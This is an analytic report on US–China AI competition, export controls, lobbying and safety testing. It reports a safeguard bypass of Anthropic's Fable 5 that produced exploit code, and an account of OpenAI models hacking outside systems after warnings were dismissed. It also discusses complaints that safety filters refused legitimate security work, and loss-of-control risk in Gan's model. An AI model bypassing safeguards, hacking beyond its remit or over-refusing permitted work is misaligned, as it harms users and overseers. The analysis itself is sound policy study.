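| Lobbying | R1 → OpenAI's submission | Documented |
| Lobbying | OpenAI's submission → US policy | Plausible |
| Lobbying | K3 → proposed bans → industry letter | Documented |
| Lobbying | Industry pressure → retreat from the bans | Plausible |
| Lobbying | Retreat → a lab's date, price or openness | Missing |

### Chip controls and DeepSeek's designs

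After the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed the H800, a version of its H100 chip that it could still sell there. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s.

The H800's limits affected how DeepSeek trained the model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a 2025 paper by DeepSeek's engineers, explains that the connections between chips in a server ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The engineers therefore avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each calculation across several chips and needs constant communication between them. Liang Wenfeng had told 36Kr in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

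The export controls are harder to connect to R1's low price. Training methods affect what a lab spends before a release, while the API price depends more on the cost of answering customers. R1 is cheap to run largely because it uses a small share of its parameters for each token and compresses the information it keeps about earlier text. Both features save money on any chip, so DeepSeek had good reason to adopt them even without the controls.

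A chip shortage also gives a lab a reason to charge more, because it can't serve everyone who wants a cheap model. DeepSeek warned customers in 2026 that V4 Pro would stay expensive until Huawei could deliver more chips. The controls may therefore have lowered DeepSeek's costs through better engineering while raising its prices through scarcity, and the net effect is unknown.

R1's influence on American firms and officials is much better documented. Altman credited it with changing how OpenAI displayed its models' reasoning, and members of Congress cited DeepSeek when they asked for limits on Nvidia's H20 chip. According to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, a government committee also approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025. The list is a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts what companies may supply to the firms on it. The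 administration never carried out the decision.

### The Huawei delay

China's response to the chip controls seems to have slowed DeepSeek's next model. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that, after R1's success, Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on them but ran into persistent technical problems, even with help from Huawei engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model.

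DeepSeek had hoped to launch R2 in May. The newspaper's anonymous sources also blamed slow data labeling, so Huawei's chips may not explain the whole delay. Still, this is a rare case in which people close to a lab linked a delayed release to a government's wishes. American policy made Nvidia's chips an unreliable choice, the Chinese government pushed for a domestic replacement, and DeepSeek lost time trying to use it.

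### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

By November 2026, American companies and the US government were both slowing Zhipu, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. One source attributed part of the delay to better safeguards against distillation at American labs. Zhipu then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but new US limits on overseas data centers could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

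Shortly before, in October, Anthropic had introduced new safeguards, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to draw out Claude's reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

Moonshot expects an even longer delay if it loses all its overseas computing. The Business Times reports that the gap between its major releases, usually about six months, could then grow to a year or more. That would move the next major model after K3 from about January 2027 to July or later. This is a worst-case forecast, and a lab that is running late has a reason to blame outside forces.

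Zhipu has already found one way to manage with less computing power. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model with a new design that Zhipu says lets it match models three or four times as large. Years of limited access to chips may have prompted the design, just as they shaped DeepSeek's V3. The data center rule cannot have prompted it, because the rule was only a week old when the model was released.

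The cycle is complete only if Chinese models were also a reason for the rule, and K3 is the best candidate. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) recounts that when Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, he also said the company had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The November rule added license requirements for five countries, including Thailand.

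But American officials and legislators had been trying to close this gap before K3. On May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items for Entities* (2026) that a 2023 license requirement also covered foreign branches of Chinese companies. Tang (2026) notes in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that in 2025 a congressman had introduced a bill on remote access to chips. K3 probably added to the pressure for a rule that officials already wanted, though the Nvidia scandal better explains the rule's timing.

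### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The second chain starts in June 2026, when the US government decided to restrict Anthropic's newest models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump orders a voluntary framework for testing models before release |
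| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and gives partners Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic disables them |
| June 26 | The government clears Mythos 5 for some US organizations; OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| June 30 | The government lifts its controls on Anthropic's models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
| July 9 | OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 generally available |

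In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for all customers, although the government had not literally ordered that.

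Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them.

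Anthropic considered this a minor problem. It tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that ability from China. But this was Anthropic's own test of one technique, and officials may have worried that someone would find a more powerful one.

Accounts conflict on what the government wanted before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable and approved its launch. But an administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Politics may also have played a part, because the administration had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models.

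Nothing public suggests that a Chinese release prompted the order. Semafor, cited in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had used the technique, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks. Even if the suspicion was right, the government was afraid of China using an American model, not responding to a Chinese one.

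The legal basis for the order was also uncertain. Lutnick used a power under a 2018 export control law that the department had never used. Experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access, which is how nearly all customers use Claude. Congress was considering the bill on Chinese companies' use of rented chips because of the same gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, later testified that no other agency had needed to approve the letter and companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" (S&P Global (2026)).

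Fable was unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic regained access for its customers partly by adding a stricter safety filter. The filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### The preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same treatment two weeks later. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the group was about 20 companies, all with government approval. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stage the release, but not that officials would approve each customer.

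General release came 13 days after the preview began. Government review probably delayed it by no more than that, since OpenAI might have staggered the launch anyway. Even so, both American interventions probably lasted longer than the few days, if any, by which R1 brought forward o3-mini's release.

The government had no such control over K3, and no evidence shows that Moonshot changed its plans because of the American restrictions.

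### "This is how you lose the AI race"

Within a day, K3 was cited in the American debate over government review of AI models. On July 17 David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser but still co-chaired a presidential advisory council, pointed to K3's results and complained that America was "tying itself in knots". He meant bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

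Axios reads the post as a possible answer to Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks had opposed such rules for years, and K3 gave him a new example to cite.

Sacks was right that American rules do not bind Moonshot. The harm from review depends on how long it takes compared with the American lead. If that lead is three to eight months, a 19-day delay is about 8 to 21 percent of it. That matters, particularly if every release is delayed. But a lab can keep training its next model while officials examine the current one, so its lead in research would shrink by less.

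Sacks also criticized American models for refusing legitimate work, saying that K3 had fixed 15 security bugs that Fable and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, would not work on. The security expert Alex Stamos replied that the administration's own "freak out", which Sacks had defended, had forced labs to make their filters so strict (quoted in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*).

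If Stamos was right, the government had made American models less useful, and a Chinese model then benefited from the comparison. The evidence only partly supports him. Anthropic did tighten Fable's filter after the order, but the filter was already unusually cautious at launch. Without tests of the same 15 bugs on the earlier version of Fable, nobody can tell whether the original filter or the tightened one was responsible.

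No rule is known to have changed because of K3. The executive order of June 2 had already ruled out mandatory licensing. Sacks had also secured a voluntary system and a 30-day limit on testing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The framework that officials showed companies on August 4 kept both.

The framework left out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" because it relies on developers' cooperation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the exemption could help Chinese open models. Officials did not publicly indicate that K3 was the reason for the exemption, and they told companies that they might still extend the framework to open models (Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*).

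### Lobbying after R1

OpenAI used DeepSeek to argue for policy changes in its March 13, 2025 submission to the White House, which was collecting ideas for the AI Action Plan. The company wrote that DeepSeek showed "our lead is not wide and is narrowing", and compared the risk of relying on Chinese models to the risk of using Huawei equipment. Its requests included the freedom to train on copyrighted works and federal protection from a patchwork of state AI laws.

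The reference to DeepSeek was clearly a response to R1, but the requests were older. OpenAI had told a British parliamentary committee more than a year earlier that it could not train leading models without copyrighted material. It had also opposed California's main AI safety bill in August 2024, saying that the federal government should set such rules. OpenAI would very likely have asked for much the same things without R1, but the release gave it a more urgent reason to offer officials.

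OpenAI's influence on the plan is hard to isolate. The final document discouraged federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules, which overlaps with what OpenAI wanted. But the White House received more than 10,000 comments, and the administration was already hostile to AI regulation.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

K3 revived proposals to keep Chinese models out of the American market. The Commerce Department had considered blacklisting several Chinese labs in 2025, and Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on July 20 that K3 was "reigniting those efforts". Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to *New York Times* interviews with current and former officials summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open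 source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

American companies responded on July 24 with an open letter, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces. The signatories argued that open models make AI cheaper, increase competition and help defenders find weaknesses. They acknowledged the risks of open weights but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted targeted legal measures against theft. The letter never mentions China, although the proposed bans on Chinese models were the reason for its timing.

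Over 270 companies and organizations had signed by August 3. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that many had a commercial interest in the outcome. Replit, which builds its programming service on other companies' models, welcomed the price pressure from Chinese labs. OpenAI had just gone through a government review of its own and may have wanted to discourage further intervention.

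OpenAI's signature is surprising because, according to The Decoder, both OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Signing is compatible with that push if OpenAI wanted something narrower than a ban. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei opposed a ban as protectionist and ineffective, but he wanted tighter chip controls, measures against distillation and stronger safety tests for all models. He also doubted that open weights help defenders more than attackers.

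The administration then backed away from the bans and turned to making American models more competitive. By mid-October it had not blacklisted any Chinese lab over distillation, according to Zhou. Industry pressure probably contributed, since executives had lobbied officials publicly and privately.

But there are other good explanations for the retreat. Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and people in the industry expected no harsh measures before then. The administration had also been holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek since 2025, long before the letter. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described officials as already defending open models on the day the letter came out, even as they accused Moonshot of theft.

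No lab is known to have changed a release date, price or license because the government retreated. Meta published Muse Glimmer 17 days after signing the letter, but in April it had already raised the possibility of returning to open weights. Beijing, meanwhile, was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, according to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Such restrictions could stop Chinese labs from publishing weights abroad, whatever Washington decided.

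The two lobbying cases would have opposite effects in the earlier calculation. OpenAI's 2025 submission urged officials to do more about Chinese competition, which would strengthen the link from firms to governments. The 2026 letter urged them to do less. If the calculation subtracted 0.4 of the firms' last reaction from the governments' next one, instead of adding it, the reactions would swing back and forth and shrink by about 19 percent a round rather than grow by 10 percent.

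## Effects on the pace of development and on safety testing

A rival's release can change when a lab releases a finished model, how fast it develops new abilities, or how much time and care it gives to testing. Each can change without the others. For example, if R1 led OpenAI to release o3-mini a few days early, customers got the model sooner, but OpenAI's research was no further along.

A price cut has even less to do with development, because the lab is selling the same model for less. It can still slow research, since lower margins leave less money for chips and new customers take up chips that researchers could have used. But a lab with more customers may find it easier to raise money for more computing power. No public figures show which effect was larger in the price war of 2026.

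A change in the release date is more likely to affect testing than training. Once a lab has trained a model, most of the remaining work is testing and launch preparation, so a lab in a hurry has little else to cut.

### Gan's model of competing labs

The most detailed recent estimate of how competition affects development comes from Gan, who compares labs that compete with the same labs under a common rule. The model covers an imagined "takeoff period". It begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It has four parts:

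1. **Computing power.** Each lab divides its chips among research into stronger models, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent. The lab chooses the share for capability research and keeps it for the whole period.
2. **Speed.** Progress rises with the square root of the computing power a lab puts into research. Its total computing power also doubles every six months, so a lab that holds back reaches the later stages with more chips. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22.1.
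3. **Danger.** Every month carries some risk of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system. The risk rises with capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at one lab wipes out the value of all of them.
4. **A prize.** Labs that finish earlier have a better chance of commercial leadership. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

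Each lab then decides whether another month of delay is worth it. Let V be the amount by which that month reduces the total danger. If one rule binds every lab, delay is worthwhile as long as V is at least r, the monthly cost of waiting for future profits. A competing lab needs

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, κ measures how much an early finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the right-hand side is

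3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%.

A competing lab would therefore delay a release by a month only if the delay added 33 times as much safety as the industry would require under a common rule. The first term is larger than r because each lab counts only its own third of the danger it adds. The second term reflects the fact that a lab that waits alone gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize. Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so their chances stay the same.

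| Case | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three competing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no reward for finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two competing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
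| Four competing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In the model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow down only to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one a common rule would bring. In the main version of the model, a small slowdown by one lab does not change the others' choices.

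Complete openness would slow the labs as much as a rule that applied to all of them. If every lab published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's work would change every lab's finishing date and danger in the same proportion. Releasing open weights is much less open than this, because the lab has usually kept the research behind the model private for months and can keep its work on the next model private too.

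### What the results depend on

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to the model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that competing labs put half their computing power into research, then chose κ to produce that result. The paper therefore estimates how much difference a common rule would make if labs raced this fast, but it isn't evidence that they do.

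Coordination helps less when the danger is lower. A common rule reduces the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if that probability is 75 percent under competition, but by only 21 points if it is 25 percent. If takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed research share.

The model's main limitation for studying action–reaction cycles is that labs choose their research share once and cannot change it when a rival releases something. It therefore excludes surprises like K3. It also excludes price wars, because the labs' payoff leaves out what customers pay. Gan's results concern a constant pressure to hurry, which could be strong even if no lab ever responded to a particular release.

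The model's formula for speed gives a rough idea of how a price war might affect the pace of development. Suppose that cheaper tokens attract so many customers that every lab has to move 10 percentage points of its computing power from research to serving them. With a research share of 40 percent, the takeoff period would last 19.3 months instead of 18. Even a large shift of chips would slow development by little more than a month, assuming the labs bought no more chips with the extra revenue.

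### Adding a Chinese lab

Gan leaves foreign rivals out. The simplest way to add a Chinese lab is to count it as a fourth competitor, which would shorten the takeoff period from 18 months to 14.6. But this treats the newcomer as an equal. A lab that finishes six months behind three level rivals would have

e^(−0.075×6) / (3 + e^(−0.075×6)) ≈ 18 percent

of the chances of winning, compared with 25 percent for a lab that kept pace, so it should put less pressure on the others.

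The effect of a fourth lab also depends on how much danger it adds. In the main version of Gan's model, the industry's total danger at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are. If each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, the pressure on each one peaks at three labs and then eases, but total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

A Chinese lab matters more if American labs agree to slow down without it. If the Chinese lab entered the takeoff period eight months late and then raced at full speed, it would finish after about 26 months with as much computing power as an American lab. With a sixth as much, roughly the ratio of Chinese to American investment in AI infrastructure, it would need about 29 months from its later start and finish after 37.

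A Chinese lab would overtake American labs that followed the 69-month rule, whether it had equal computing power or a sixth as much. American labs that delayed by at most 12 months would finish after 30 months, ahead of the Chinese lab with a sixth of the computing power but behind the one with equal power. On these assumptions, the United States could slow down moderately on its own if it kept its advantage in chips, but the longer, much safer slowdown would require China's agreement. The calculation does not account for anything the Chinese lab learns from American models.

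### Evidence on testing time

Rendall and colleagues warn that trying to reach AGI first risks a "race to the bottom" on safety practices and regulation. There is some evidence that testing has become shorter, but little of it concerns China.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its newest models. Some testers had less than a week with o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. METR, an independent group, also wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. The rivals the newspaper named were the American companies Meta, Google and xAI.

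The report came 12 weeks after R1, so DeepSeek may have added to that pressure. But the final test of o3 came almost four months after the model was announced, and it may have been short as much because OpenAI was late finishing the version it wanted to sell as because of any competitor.

That same month, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for severe risks. A new clause allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and announce publicly that it is relaxing them. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

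The clause names no company or country. A capable Chinese open-weight model would be an obvious trigger, because users can remove its safeguards. But to trigger the clause, a model has to be dangerous in the relevant area as well as popular, and K3 did poorly on the hardest hacking tests. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause because of a Chinese model.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Because a senior executive gave competition as a reason, the change is good evidence that rivals affect safety policy, but he was speaking of competitors in general. Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distillation in the same week, but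 no public document connects the two events.

The documents that name Chinese models are about government rules. OpenAI cited DeepSeek when it asked the White House for lighter regulation in 2025, and David Sacks cited K3 when he argued against requiring federal approval of new models. Neither document shows that a lab shortened its own tests.

In other cases, Chinese competition did not affect safety testing. Outside testers had finished with o3-mini before R1 appeared, so even if OpenAI brought the launch forward, this did not shorten their testing. In July 2025, OpenAI also postponed gpt-oss to run more safety tests, even though Chinese developers released strong open models that month.

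Trump revoked Biden's AI rules on the day DeepSeek released R1, then ordered a voluntary safety review of frontier models in June 2026. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this as a full circle in 17 months. Chinese models became much stronger during that time, but their progress did not prevent the government from reviving the review.

Poor testing can also have causes inside a company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 29, 2026 *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Competition may have made the executives less receptive to those warnings, but they were responsible for dismissing them.

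### When labs hold back

Cases in which labs slow down can also test whether rivals largely determine a lab's pace. If they do, a lab would rarely slow down while rivals are close behind, and rivals would take advantage when it did.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for about six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. OpenAI went ahead, and Amodei said the delay had real commercial consequences. This is much like Gan's result for one lab's restraint, although OpenAI may not have known that Anthropic was waiting.

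Labs could avoid that problem by acting together. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain.) The one-page document asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behavior;
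- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord, which no Chinese lab signed, is voluntary and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu describes it as Washington's response to a series of safety failures, not to anything China had done. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks saw it as a sign that the companies were accepting responsibility.

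The accord also sets no limit on how fast labs develop AI, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow them down. It could still make development safer, but competition would reduce the benefit. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, competing labs would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4.1 percent. Gan's model does not cover the audits themselves, which could prevent harm by catching a dangerous AI model before its release.

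### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as their developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

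The company had also paused model launches and, as an experiment, would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into stronger ones. More than 100 employees were moving to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The paused launches change release dates, the later training run and the waiting period change the speed of development, and the extra staff can improve testing.

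Anthropic's delay is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong Chinese models force every American lab to go faster. It came four months after K3, when Chinese models trailed the frontier by less than their long-run average. But Anthropic was in a good position to wait, because it had the highest revenue of any lab and several recent releases on sale.

### What Amodei said about China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a full stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and welcomed a plan for the two governments to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

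He used to be more doubtful about slowing down. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself with legislation "absolutely correct". He suggested building a lead first, so that if the United States were two years ahead, it might use six months of that time to make its models safe. In a policy paper, Anthropic similarly hopes for a "commanding lead" by 2028 so that democracies can avoid a neck-and-neck race with China.

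The 2026 delay roughly fits this rule. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is about 23 percent of a six-month lead and 12 percent of a 12-month one, compared with 25 percent in his earlier example. But it is 45 percent of the 93-day gap measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December.

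However, Amodei judged the six weeks "very substantial" mainly because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore had more to lose to OpenAI and Google than to Moonshot, at least by his estimate of the gaps.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and that it has other ways to restrain China. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he objects to Anthropic's strategy of raising the industry's safety standards by leading it, because a leading lab encourages others to copy its safety practices but also to develop AI faster.

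### How much time the delay gained

A six-week delay in training delays new abilities by less than six weeks, because research continues in the meantime and the later run can use better methods. The AI Futures Project estimated that such a delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

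The waiting periods would have a larger effect, because they would apply to one model after another. Amodei proposed that legislation should require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's median estimates are:

| Waiting period before a new model can help with research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the takeoff period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
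| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. They also depend on a lab keeping to the rule for years, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

Lifland doubts that delays of this size are enough. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Gan's figures also suggest that the lead is too short, since the common rule adds 51 months and a lead of six to 12 months would cover less than a quarter of that. But they are not independent evidence, because Gan took the main inputs from Lifland's organization.

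Holding back a finished model may also gain less time when Chinese labs publish comparable ones. Commey adds together the rates at which people can find a substitute through different routes, including theft, distillation and foreign releases. With the paper's illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers would need an average of 12.6 months and defenders 17. Suppose a Chinese lab now offers an additional route that takes six months on average. This adds 2 per year to both rates, and the averages fall to

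12 / (0.95 + 2) ≈ 4.1 months and 12 / (0.70 + 2) ≈ 4.4 months.

Withholding the American model would then keep the ability from attackers for about a third as long, at least for tasks the Chinese model does equally well.

### Whether Chinese labs changed their pace

No Chinese lab is known to have slowed down voluntarily in response to Anthropic's announcement or the accord. *Qiushi* warned in November about AI escaping human control, which shows official concern but not a change in any lab's plans. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was late because of limits on computing power and distillation, according to people familiar with the model, so the delay is not evidence of restraint.

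There is no sign that Chinese labs sped up to exploit the delay either. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available by December 3, three days after Amodei's essay, but Moonshot must have trained it before then. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 a week before the essay.

*America First*, a commentary on K3, argues that coordinated limits on the pace of American AI would probably also slow open models elsewhere. This is plausible for Chinese labs that learn from new American models, as DeepSeek and Moonshot did from o1. But the argument applies more to limits on releases than to limits on private research. If Anthropic delayed training its next model but kept selling its current ones, Chinese labs could keep learning from those.

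It is too early to tell which effect will be larger. Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months, so a model it started in response to the delay would probably not reach customers until well into 2027.
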